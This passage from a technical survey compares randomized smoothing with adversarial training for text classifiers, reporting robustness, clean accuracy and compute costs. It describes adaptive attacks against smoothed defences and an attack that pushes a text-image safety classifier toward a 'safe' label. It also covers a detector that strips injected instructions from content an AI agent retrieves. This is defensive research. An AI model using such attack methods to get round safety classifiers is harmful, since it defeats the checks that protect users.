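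*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives further evidence that noise can defeat an attack without making the model more robust. Its method, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise to the vectors entering each layer when the model classifies a text. It needs no special training, uses no voting and gives no certificate. The noise disturbs the attack's word ranking, so the attack targets words that matter little. In one news item, for example, the noise made "Yesterday" appear more important than "Airlines".

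They tested it under the limits of the 2021 benchmark. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 41.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| FreeLB | 49.9 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| *SAFER* | 46.7 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 63.6 |
| RanMASK | 54.6 | 54.2 | 35.8 | 54.1 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 63.7 |

Both smoothing methods beat FreeLB on IMDB, by wide margins with RoBERTa. But AdvFooler roughly equals *SAFER* there, so much of the smoothing methods' advantage could also come from confusing the attacker. Hoang and colleagues did not test FreeLB++. Their undefended BERT kept 36.8% accuracy under attack on AG News, almost twice the 19.1% in the original benchmark, even though the stated limits were the same. Results are therefore much safer to compare within one set of experiments than between papers.

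### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

Every defence that uses synonyms was much more accurate under attack when it had access to the attacker's synonym list. On AG News under TextFooler, access raised the accuracy of *SAFER* from 31.8% to 46.6% and that of DNE, which trains on blends of synonyms, from 28.7% to 44.9%. The gain for *SAFER* closed three quarters of its gap with FreeLB++, even with averaged scores.

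Li, Xu and colleagues recommend withholding the list, which is the right way to test a defence meant to stop unknown attackers. It is less suitable for testing whether a method works within the perturbation set it was designed for. The 14.8-point gain for *SAFER* suggests that its low benchmark score is due as much to words missing from its list as to a weakness in smoothing. FreeLB++ and RanMASK have no such list, so missing words cannot explain their scores.

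### The 2025 comparison

*AdaptDel* contains a newer comparison, which includes attacks that insert and delete words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues compared FreeLB with *CERT-ED* and AdaptDel, which both delete words at random and take a vote. The attacks BAE-I and CLARE may insert, delete or replace words. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace them, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The table gives the percentage of 200 texts from each dataset that each model still classified correctly.

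| Dataset and defence | BAE-I | CLARE | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, FreeLB | 73.0 | 73.5 | 6.0 | 48.5 | 10.0 |
| IMDB, CERT-ED | 69.0 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| IMDB, AdaptDel | 66.0 | 66.5 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| SpamAssassin, FreeLB | 96.0 | 96.0 | 57.5 | 79.5 | 51.0 |
| SpamAssassin, CERT-ED | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| SpamAssassin, AdaptDel | 94.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
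| LUN, FreeLB | 99.0 | 97.5 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LUN, CERT-ED | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LUN, AdaptDel | 96.0 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 95.5 |

Smoothing does far better than FreeLB against word replacement on film reviews and spam. FreeLB is slightly ahead under BAE-I and CLARE on all three datasets, by at most seven points. With 200 texts, the sampling error is up to seven points either way, so these leads and the differences between *CERT-ED* and AdaptDel are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues treat their two smoothing methods as broadly equal under attack and claim an advantage for AdaptDel only in certified radius.

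In both the 2025 results and the 2021 benchmark, the best smoothing method beat ordinary FreeLB under TextFooler on IMDB, and the ranking changed with the attack. However, RanMASK scored lower than FreeLB on IMDB in 2021 (22.0% against 29.4%) and higher in 2025 (43.0% against 10.0%). The attack limits differed, and the smoothed classifiers in 2025 counted votes, which the earlier benchmark had avoided because votes hide so much from the attacker. This concealment may be particularly strong on SpamAssassin, where the votes are nearly unanimous.

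FreeLB was also a weak representative of adversarial training. Its accuracy on IMDB, 6.0% under BERT-Attack and 10.0% under TextFooler, barely differed from that of an undefended RoBERTa in *CERT-ED*, which kept 9.2% and 8.0% under somewhat different limits. The 2021 benchmark had already shown that FreeLB's usual search region was too small, but the 2025 comparison did not include FreeLB++. The comparison therefore shows that deletion and voting beat ordinary FreeLB against these replacement attacks, but not whether they beat stronger adversarial training.

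The rules for stopping an attack also affect the scores. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues allowed 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and counted a timeout as a success for the defence. A smoothed classifier needs 100 forward passes to answer one query, so a time limit can raise its score simply because it is slow.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues report *CERT-ED* experiments in which attacks had a ten-minute limit. On a dataset of long satirical news articles, every CLARE attack on *CERT-ED* and RanMASK ran out of time, so accuracy under attack was the same as on unmodified text, at 93.2% and 91.2% respectively. These figures do not show how the models would have fared if the attacks had finished. On AG News, RanMASK was more accurate than *CERT-ED* under CLARE, at 77.3% compared with 67.9%, but *CERT-ED* runs faster and so faced an average of 8,891 queries, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK.

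An attack can also be too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. The undefended RoBERTa kept 92.1% accuracy on SpamAssassin under CLARE and 94.8% under BAE-I. Scores of around 95% for the defended models under these attacks are therefore poor evidence that the defences work.

### Which adversarial training carries over to other attacks

FreeLB's uneven results leave it unclear how far training against one kind of edit helps against another. Tamber and colleagues studied this in models that score text. They varied the strength of each kind of training and measured how many edits an attack then needed to succeed.

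The table shows their results for a reranker, a model that orders passages by relevance to a search query. The first three columns give the average number of steps an attacker took to edit an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. Higher figures are better, and failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score, so lower figures are better.

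| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding shifts | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted sentences | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

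Training on simple edits, such as misspellings and deleted, duplicated or swapped words, also made the reranker harder to attack with HotFlip and with replacements from a masked language model. HotFlip training had a similar effect. Training on embedding shifts helped less. Training on paraphrases, which teaches a model to score rewordings alike, had almost no effect, so the combined training left them out.

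No form of training on small edits gave much protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to attack by editing words. In reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers, however, the same training helped against word edits. HotFlip attacks on one reward model took an average of 142 steps after this training, up from 94.

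Even the best training mostly delayed the attacker. HotFlip still succeeded against 88.3% of the passages after the reranker was trained on HotFlip swaps, down from 97.9%. Smaller attack budgets had made these models look more robust than they were, so the 2025 comparison, which limited attacks to 3,000 queries, may also overstate robustness.

Training on embedding shifts gave a weak result for the reranker but works well in FreeLB++, and the reason may be how each method computes the shifts. The reranker trained on a single gradient step confined to a ball, whereas FreeLB++ takes up to 30 steps without that constraint. The 2021 benchmark found that this difference matters a great deal for classifiers, but nobody has shown that it would help a reranker.

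Smoothing by random deletion does not need examples of each kind of edit, because its certificate covers any edits up to a certain number, however the attacker chose them. But each inserted word counts as an edit, and the sentences inserted in the reranker test had at least five words. The median certified radius of *CERT-ED* at 90% deletion is two words for film reviews and three for news items, so the certificate for a typical text of either kind would not cover the insertion.

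### Attacking a randomized defence on its own terms

An attack designed for an ordinary classifier treats each score as reliable. Against a randomized defence, an attack has to estimate how each edit changes the expected vote, or the expected score, over many random copies. It should then choose the edit that damages that average most, as Salman and colleagues did for images. A single noisy answer, or an attack on the base classifier alone, does not reliably show which edits will change the vote.

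The estimate can take a lot of computation. Suppose the correct label has about 90% of the vote, and an attacker wants to compare two edits whose true effects differ by one percentage point. With n independent random copies of each edited text, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

For 100 copies this is 4.2 percentage points, which is much larger than the effect. Reducing it to half a point takes 7,200 copies per edit, or 360,000 forward passes to compare 50 candidates for one word. An attacker who has the model can avoid most of this computation by reusing the same random deletions for each candidate. At a deletion rate of 90%, nine out of ten copies omit the replaced word and are therefore identical for every candidate, so the attacker can run only the copies that keep the word.

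None of these comparisons tested *SAFER* or the deletion methods against an attack of this kind. Li, Xu and colleagues restored part of the attacker's signal by averaging scores. The attacks in *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* queried the smoothed classifier, but they were standard programs that used the votes of 100 copies. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. They expect such an attacker to recover word rankings close to the undefended model's, which would undo much of AdvFooler's protection.

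*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests an attack adapted to smoothing on a classifier that receives a text and an image together. The attack tries to make the smoothed classifier label the pair "safe". It estimates the probability of that label from randomly altered copies of the pair, and raises it by alternately changing the image and a string of tokens added to the end of the text. The experiment checks how tight the certificate is and does not compare smoothing with adversarial training.

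Random votes can also make a defence look worse than it is. If each copy has a 55% chance of voting for the correct label, a vote over 100 copies will give that label fewer than 50 votes about 13% of the time. An attack that submits fifty similar texts is then almost certain to get at least one wrong answer, although the text that produced it would usually be classified correctly if resubmitted. In the 2025 comparison, AdaptDel's accuracy on unmodified film reviews varied between 86.0% and 89.0% across attack runs, while FreeLB's stayed at 94.0%. A fair test would resubmit each successful text several times. Hoang and colleagues did this in one experiment, taking the most common answer from five repeats.

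### Certified accuracy on IMDB

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every edit in its perturbation set. *SAFER* compares smoothing with interval bound propagation on IMDB, using the same synonym table for both and allowing every word to change.

| Method | Model | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | Convolutional network | 78.74% |
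| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | Convolutional network | 79.74% |
| *SAFER* | Convolutional network | 81.16% |
| *SAFER* | Character-level network | 82.03% |
| *SAFER* | BERT | 87.35% |

Most of smoothing's lead comes from its ability to certify BERT. The certified figures are not directly comparable with the accuracies under attack. In the *SAFER* experiments, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, while the certificate implies that, apart from sampling error, no attack limited to the synonym table could push the smoothed version below 87.35%. Yet in the 2021 benchmark, *SAFER*'s accuracy under TextFooler was only 39.5%. The attacker there used a different synonym list and could try up to 50 words at each position, while *SAFER*'s table includes only words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (a measure that equals 1 when two vectors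 point the same way). The benchmark also averaged scores over 16 copies, whereas the certificate covers the vote over all possible copies.

Even for a single method, certified accuracy can vary with the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their own synonym lists, while their method reached 79.74% with *SAFER*'s table. A direct comparison with adversarial training would have to test the voting classifier and a model such as FreeLB++ against attacks that all use the same table. *SAFER* compares its certificates only with interval bounds, so it does not show how FreeLB++ would perform against attacks that use its table.

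## What each method does to accuracy on unmodified text

Most of the text a classifier receives comes from people who are not trying to fool it, so extra mistakes on ordinary text count against a defence. In measurements on unmodified text, some defences make a classifier slightly more accurate, while others lower its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Yet researchers often assume that robustness has to lower accuracy on unmodified text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026), for example, states this as a general finding.

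### Losses that no method can avoid

Some loss of accuracy comes from the task itself. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" are one insertion apart and have opposite labels, so certifying the correct label for either sentence at radius one forces a wrong label on the other.

Suppose 10% of the texts in a test set belong to pairs like this, and a classifier correctly classifies and certifies all the others. If it also classifies both texts in every pair correctly, it has 100% clean accuracy and 90% certified accuracy. Certifying one text from each pair instead would raise its certified accuracy to 95% but lower its clean accuracy to 95%.

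In smoothing by deletion at a rate of 90%, inserting one word into any text can change a label's share of the vote by at most ten percentage points. If there are only two labels and the inserted word changes which one is correct, the classifier can get both versions right only by narrow votes, such as 53% positive for one and 48% for the other. When the vote is this close, a sample of 1,000 votes will sometimes give the wrong label.

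For synonym substitution, Jia and colleagues chose replacement words so that the edited text would probably keep its label. If the label never changes, a classifier that labels every text correctly has perfect clean and robust accuracy. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the model, the training or the proof, so a better method could in principle remove it.

### Smoothing with larger pools of synonyms

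*SAFER* varied the size of the pool from which each random replacement word is drawn, using a convolutional network on IMDB. The last column below shows the share of correct answers that had a certificate, calculated as certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Pool size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct answers with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 74% |
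| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 87% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 92% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 96% |

Certified accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the certified share, and it peaks in the middle of the range because the share rises as clean accuracy falls. Going from 20 words to 100 raises the share by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises the share by only four more points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 20.

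The certified share rises because larger pools overlap more. Suppose ten words in a review each have a pool that differs from a synonym's pool by one member. With pools of 20, the product of the overlaps is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and certification requires a vote of about 90 to 10. With pools of 100, the product is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and a vote of 60 to 40 is enough. Larger pools also contain whole groups of linked synonyms more often, and the overlap for those groups is exactly 1.

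A set of 100 synonyms gives most of this benefit. Words added beyond that come from longer chains of synonyms and are less like the original word, so the random copies lose more of the review's meaning. With 1,000 words in the set, almost every correct answer has a certificate, but the classifier is wrong on nearly a third of the reviews.

The sweep has no figure for the same network without smoothing, so it does not show the full drop in accuracy. For BERT, the undefended model classified 91% of reviews correctly, and the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Clean accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, so smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most about 3.7 points.

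### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting or masking 90% of a text removes far more than swapping synonyms does, but on some tasks it barely lowers accuracy. The table shows the clean accuracies, in per cent, that Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report, and the average number of words left at a 90% deletion rate. AdaptDel+ sets its own deletion rates.

| Dataset | Words left at 90% | Undefended RoBERTa | CERT-ED, 90% | RanMASK, 90% | AdaptDel+ |
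|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 23 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 97.65 | 96.93 |
| LUN | 27 | 99.16 | 98.20 | 97.91 | 95.09 |
| IMDB | 23 | 93.48 | 88.26 | 86.87 | 88.06 |
| Yelp | 13 | 69.25 | 58.57 | 57.15 | 56.22 |

*CERT-ED* lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on spam, 1.0 on unreliable news, 5.2 on film reviews and 10.7 on Yelp's five-star ratings. The spam test set has 2,378 emails, so 0.2 points is about five emails and could easily be chance. The 1.0-point loss on unreliable news more than doubles the number of errors, from 54 to about 116 in 6,454 articles.

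Text length does not explain the differences in accuracy loss. Spam emails and film reviews both average about 230 words and keep about 23 after deletion, but the loss on reviews is 25 times as large. AG News items keep only about four words, but when Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested 1,000 of them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.0%, half the loss on film reviews.

The likely explanation is the number of words that point to the right label, which is in line with what Huang, Marchant and colleagues say about sentiment. If 30 words in an email mark it as spam, an average copy keeps about three of them, and only 4% of copies lose all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If a review's verdict depends on one word, 90% of the copies lack that word. The votes from those copies depend on the rest of the review, which may praise the actors in a film that the reviewer disliked. Yelp is probably harder still, because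 a four-star review may differ from a five-star one by only a few qualifying words.

Results at lower deletion rates show how much clean accuracy is lost for each additional edit of certified radius. The table gives AdaptDel's results at different minimum deletion rates. Each entry gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius in brackets.

| Lowest deletion rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
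|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.25 | 93.48 | 98.02 | 99.16 |
| 50% | 67.89 (0.16) | 94.64 (0.34) | 98.15 (0.53) | 99.32 (0.53) |
| 70% | 65.33 (0.41) | 91.29 (1.01) | 97.98 (1.61) | 99.10 (1.55) |
| 80% | 63.13 (0.61) | 90.59 (1.61) | 97.98 (3.20) | 98.74 (2.96) |
| 90% | 56.98 (0.99) | 87.99 (2.86) | 97.73 (6.25) | 97.88 (5.65) |
| 95% | 48.40 (1.41) | 85.25 (4.26) | 97.69 (11.58) | 96.19 (9.64) |

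At a minimum rate of 50%, the smoothed classifier is more accurate than the undefended model on three of the four tasks. The gains on spam and news are too small to mean much, but the 1.2-point gain on IMDB means 290 more of the 25,000 reviews are classified correctly. That gain could come from training on a fresh random half of each review, which works like a larger training set, or from the vote, which averages out some of the model's errors.

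The robustness at this setting is slight, however. Certifying a text against one replaced word at a 50% rate requires a unanimous vote, which no finite sample can prove, so only longer texts with higher rates get a certificate. The effect of smoothing on clean accuracy varies widely by task. Between the 50% and 95% settings, each one-edit increase in mean radius lowers clean accuracy by about 0.04 points on spam, 0.3 on LUN, 2.4 on IMDB and 16 on Yelp.

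### Replacing words at random

Randomly replacing tokens can lower accuracy much more than deleting them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* smooths a safety classifier that labels a text and an image together. To smooth the text, the method replaces each eligible token with a set probability, drawing the replacement at random from the whole vocabulary.

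When any token in the prompt could be replaced, accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7% at a replacement rate of 10%, to 32.4% at 25% and to 3.8% at 50%. When only tokens in a suffix could be replaced, accuracy at the same rates was 100%, 94.9% and 88.8%, because the classifier still received the original prompt intact. However, the guarantee is narrower in the second case. It covers only tokens appended to the prompt, not changes an attacker makes inside it.

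The collapse is partly due to the test. The experimenters kept only text-image pairs that the classifier already labelled unsafe, which is probably why accuracy starts at 100%, and any change of label then counts as an error. They also note that changing one or two tokens often switched the decision. A random token can add false information, whereas a deletion only removes some. *CERT-ED* also fine-tunes its base classifier on texts with deleted words, so the model has learned to classify fragments. The 25% result therefore doesn't show that smoothing a whole text must ruin accuracy.

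### Why small embedding shifts can help

The adversarial training methods with the best clean accuracy move a text's embeddings only slightly. For a small radius ε, the worst loss in the ball around the embeddings X is approximately

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ≈ L(f_θ(X), y) + ε ‖∇_X L(f_θ(X), y)‖

The second term penalizes the length of the gradient. This favours a classifier whose output changes slowly around the training texts over one that fits each text with a sharp local adjustment. The penalty is a form of regularization, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A large pretrained model fine-tuned on a few thousand texts can easily fit such patterns, so the penalty may improve its accuracy on new texts.

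The ball is also too small to contain another word's embedding, so training on points inside it gives the model extra examples whose labels are almost certainly correct. Even FreeLB++, with its much longer search, had higher clean accuracy than undefended BERT in the 2021 benchmark, by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB.

### Why convex hulls and interval bounds cost accuracy

Searching the convex hull of each word's synonyms lets all the words move at once, each as far as its synonyms. This can add much more to the loss than searching a ball of radius ε around the whole text. Suppose a review has n words and the gradient has the same length g at each of them. The ball adds about ε g √n to the loss. If every word could move by ε independently, the loss would increase by about ε g n, which is 15 times as much for a 231-word review. The distance between two synonyms is also usually much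 greater than ε.

Such a strong penalty can suppress differences that the classifier needs. "Superb" is stronger evidence of a favourable review than "good", but the two may count as synonyms, and training on blends of them teaches the model to treat them alike. ASCC trains this way, and in the 2021 benchmark its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower than undefended BERT's on AG News and 4.3 points lower on IMDB.

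Interval bound propagation is stricter still, because it requires the network to give the right label everywhere in a box around the synonyms' vectors. The box can extend along every coordinate, whereas the convex hull of five word vectors has at most four dimensions, however many coordinates they have. Most of the box matches no word or blend of words.

Training on interval bounds can create a conflict between labels even when the texts themselves don't conflict. Suppose the word in a positive one-word text can have the vector (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the word in a negative one can have (0, 1) or (1, 0). A flexible network could label all four words correctly, but both pairs have the same box, the unit square. If the network gives some point in the square a probability p of being positive, its losses there for the two labels are −log p and −log(1 − p), which average at least log 2, or about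 0.69. A network trained only on the interval bound therefore minimizes its loss by giving both labels a probability of one half on every text, so it can't fit even its training data.

Jia and colleagues transform the word vectors before drawing the boxes, which could separate the two pairs. Their objective also adds the ordinary loss, weighted by 1 − κ, to the bound, weighted by κ.

If one network has an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a bound of 3.0, and another has a loss of 0.4 and a bound of 0.6, their mixtures are 0.1 + 2.9κ and 0.4 + 0.2κ. The second mixture is lower once κ exceeds about 0.11, so training then favors the network with a higher loss on unmodified text but a much better bound. Jia and colleagues start with κ at zero and raise it to a chosen maximum as the boxes grow, so the network can learn the task first.

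Some of this drop in accuracy is due to the loose bound, and a tighter proof would reduce it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used a tighter input region for typos and still found lower accuracy on unmodified text.

### Choosing the share of adversarial examples

A developer can also control the cost by mixing adversarial and ordinary examples. Liu and colleagues did this with a detector for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers or payment systems on a person's behalf. The detector reads the pages and emails that an agent retrieves and removes sentences that look like malicious instructions. Its training minimizes

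α × (loss on adversarial versions) + (1 − α) × (loss on the originals)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 1 trains the detector only on adversarial versions. Liu and colleagues produced those versions either by using projected gradient steps to shift the numbers that represent each malicious sentence, or by having a language model paraphrase the malicious instructions, without testing the paraphrases against the detector.

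Liu and colleagues judged the detector's side effects by how well the agent completed its users' tasks, which suffers when the detector removes harmless sentences. Changing α gave a smooth trade-off between security and task completion. Adversarial training often made the agent considerably more secure while moderately reducing task completion, and paraphrases tended to work somewhat better than embedding shifts. The trade-off differed a lot between applications, so they suggest tuning the detector for each one.

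Accuracy on unmodified text may fall because only the malicious sentences have adversarial versions. As the share of these versions in the training data grows, the detector learns to treat a wider range of sentences as malicious, probably including some harmless ones.

### Comparing defences at equal clean accuracy

Every method above has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, so comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading. On AG News, RanMASK with 80% of words masked has a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a median certified radius of two. With 90% masked, the radius rises to four, but clean accuracy falls to about 92%. A method with a radius of three could look better or worse than RanMASK depending on the masking rate used in the comparison.

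In the 2021 benchmark, RanMASK with averaged scores gained robustness to TextFooler on AG News at a masking rate of 90%, but its clean accuracy at that rate was 2.8 points below undefended BERT's. Masking only 5% hides about two words of a news item, which should leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, but it also left RanMASK barely more robust than undefended BERT. FreeLB++ was more robust than either version and lost no clean accuracy.

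The same adjustment changes the comparison between AdaptDel and *CERT-ED*. At 90%, AdaptDel has a larger mean radius than *CERT-ED* but slightly lower clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between AdaptDel's results at 80% and 90% gives an estimate of its radius at *CERT-ED*'s clean accuracy.

| Dataset | AdaptDel's lead in radius, both at 90% | Estimated lead at equal clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
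| Yelp | 32% | 19% |
| IMDB | 22% | 16% |
| LUN | 14% | None |

The straight line probably understates AdaptDel's radius a little, because AdaptDel's results curve above it, but a good part of AdaptDel's lead still comes from giving up clean accuracy. AdaptDel+ gains even more from this. On spam, raising AdaptDel's minimum rate to 95% gives a mean radius of 11.58, close to AdaptDel+'s 12.35, with clean accuracy 0.8 points higher. On Yelp, AdaptDel with a 90% minimum rate has both a larger mean radius and higher clean accuracy than AdaptDel+.

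Clean accuracy also affects accuracy under attack, because texts the model already misclassifies still count as errors. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested FreeLB and *CERT-ED* on 200 film reviews. FreeLB's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 73.0% under the BAE-I attack, and *CERT-ED*'s fell from 88.5% to 69.0%. Both kept 78% of their correct answers, so the four-point gap under attack reflects FreeLB's higher accuracy on unmodified reviews.

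Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Under TextFooler, FreeLB's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.0% to 10.0%, and *CERT-ED*'s from 88.0% to 53.0%. If such an attack has altered a fraction *a* of incoming reviews, the overall accuracies in percent are 94 − 84*a* and 88 − 35*a*. These are equal when *a* is about 0.12, so *CERT-ED* makes fewer mistakes only if more than about one review in eight has been altered. A stronger form of adversarial training would raise that threshold, as would an attack designed to defeat the vote. On spam, both methods classified 97.0% of the unmodified emails correctly, so choosing *CERT-ED* over FreeLB meant no loss of clean accuracy.

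## Computing cost in training and in use

Where smoothing loses little or no accuracy, as in spam classification, its main drawback is the computation it needs. Adversarial training adds computation during training, but the trained model usually classifies a text in one forward pass. DNE is an exception because it averages over blends of synonyms at prediction time. Smoothing adds little to each training step, but every prediction needs a vote over hundreds or thousands of altered copies of the text. Which method needs less computation overall depends mostly on how many texts the classifier will handle.

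### Counting passes in training

A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the model's weights and the values passed between its layers. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic per text as three forward passes.

Projected gradient ascent with K steps runs the model forward and backward K times to find the shift and once more to update the model. This takes 3(K + 1) passes, or K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. FreeLB needs no separate update, so it takes 3K passes.

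A word-substitution attack uses forward passes almost exclusively, but it needs many of them. Suppose the attack takes Q queries per text, and the developer attacks a share γ of the training texts and then trains on the originals and the altered texts together. The cost per original text in each epoch is

3(1 + γ) + γQ

TextFooler averaged 357 queries on AG News and 1,134 on IMDB in the tests by Jin and colleagues. The table uses those figures with γ = 20%, the share that A2T uses.

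| Training method | Forward passes per text per epoch | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| Random deletion or masking | 3 | 1 |
| FreeLB, 3 steps | 9 | 3 |
| FreeLB, 30 steps | 90 | 30 |
| Projected gradient ascent, 30 steps | 93 | 31 |
| TextFooler on 20% of AG News | 75 | 25 |
| TextFooler on 20% of IMDB | 230 | 77 |

The figures in the TextFooler rows are probably too low, because the query counts come from attacks on an undefended model and a more robust model usually takes more queries to fool. Other search algorithms can need far more compute, up to tens of thousands of forward passes for a single adversarial text according to Yoo and Qi. At 20,000 queries per text, attacking a fifth of the texts would make training take more than 1,300 times the usual compute.

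### Measured times for adversarial training

Counting only the classifier's passes also leaves out the time an attack spends running other models. Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a fine-tuned BERT. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or about 17 seconds per review. Switching it to A2T's gradient ranking cut the total to 8,760 seconds. A2T itself, which also uses a smaller sentence-comparison model to check meaning, took 5,988 seconds. The smaller model therefore saved nearly a third of the time that remained after the change in ranking.

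A2T trains on 4,000 adversarial reviews in each of three epochs. Generating all 12,000 takes about 20 hours at six seconds each, compared with 58 hours for TextFooler. Both estimates assume that every attack succeeds, so the real times would be longer.

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares the training times of several methods on 8,500 one-sentence film reviews. Its own method runs an attack on a tenth of the training texts, then adds a penalty for the distance between the model's internal representations of the original and altered texts. Two of the other methods, InfoBERT and DSRM, shift the embeddings, as FreeLB++ does. InfoBERT takes several gradient steps per update, and DSRM applies a shift only when the loss falls below a threshold.

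The table gives GPU time for seven epochs of training BERT, as a multiple of ordinary training time. The last column shows accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Method | Generating texts | Training | Total | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| TextFooler texts added to the data | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 11.8% |
| DSRM | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 20.0% |
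| SemRoDe | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 39.0% |
| A2T | 7.3 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 13.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 16.4% |
| InfoBERT | 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 19.6% |

FreeLB++'s figure of 12.7 corresponds to about 13 gradient steps by the count above. A2T takes a long time to generate texts, even though its attack was much faster than TextFooler in Yoo and Qi's timings. This is probably because A2T generates a new set of texts before every adversarial epoch.

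More computation did not bring more robustness in this experiment. SemRoDe took about a quarter of the time of FreeLB++ and had more than twice its accuracy under attack. It still led when trained on a different attack from the one used in the test, scoring 38.2% under TextFooler after training on texts from PWWS. FreeLB++, which did very well on AG News in the 2021 benchmark, gained only 2.6 points over ordinary training. With 500 test texts, sampling error alone could explain that difference.

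DSRM's low training time is for seven epochs, but Formento and colleagues extended its training to 50 epochs on this dataset and kept the best model. At the same rate, 50 epochs would take about 17 times as long as the seven epochs of ordinary training.

### Training a classifier for smoothing

Deleting or masking words at random takes almost no time compared with a pass through BERT, but the base classifier may need more epochs because each epoch uses a different fragment of each text.

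Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues trained AdaptDel, CERT-ED and an undefended model for up to 200 epochs each, stopping early if the loss on held-out texts had not improved for 25 epochs. Because all three followed the same rule, their epoch counts can be compared. The undefended model stopped after 30 to 55 epochs, AdaptDel after 55 to 155, and CERT-ED after 40 to 65.

Deletion also shortens the text, which makes each epoch faster. The table shows total hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, calculated as the number of epochs times the time per epoch.

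| Dataset | Undefended | RanMASK, 90% | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52 | 104 | 39 | 43 | 79 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| LUN | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Training with deletion often took less time than ordinary training, despite the extra epochs. Because masked words still occupy positions in the input, RanMASK took about twice as long as ordinary training or more, except on spam. Huang, Marchant and colleagues trained on 108,000 items from AG News, and total training time was 9.3 hours for the undefended model, 13.9 for RanMASK and 6.4 for *CERT-ED*, which uses deletion.

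AdaptDel+ also requires a one-time search for the best number of words to keep, before the classifier goes into use. This search involves computing certificates for many training texts at several settings. It took 9.5 hours for Yelp, 12 hours each for IMDB and LUN, and 8 hours for SpamAssassin, whose classifier had trained in about 15 minutes.

### Predictions and certificates

A certified prediction with *CERT-ED* or AdaptDel takes 5,000 forward passes, 1,000 for the label and 4,000 for the certificate. The table gives the total measured time for both stages, in seconds per text.

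| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Yelp | 9.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| IMDB | 13.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
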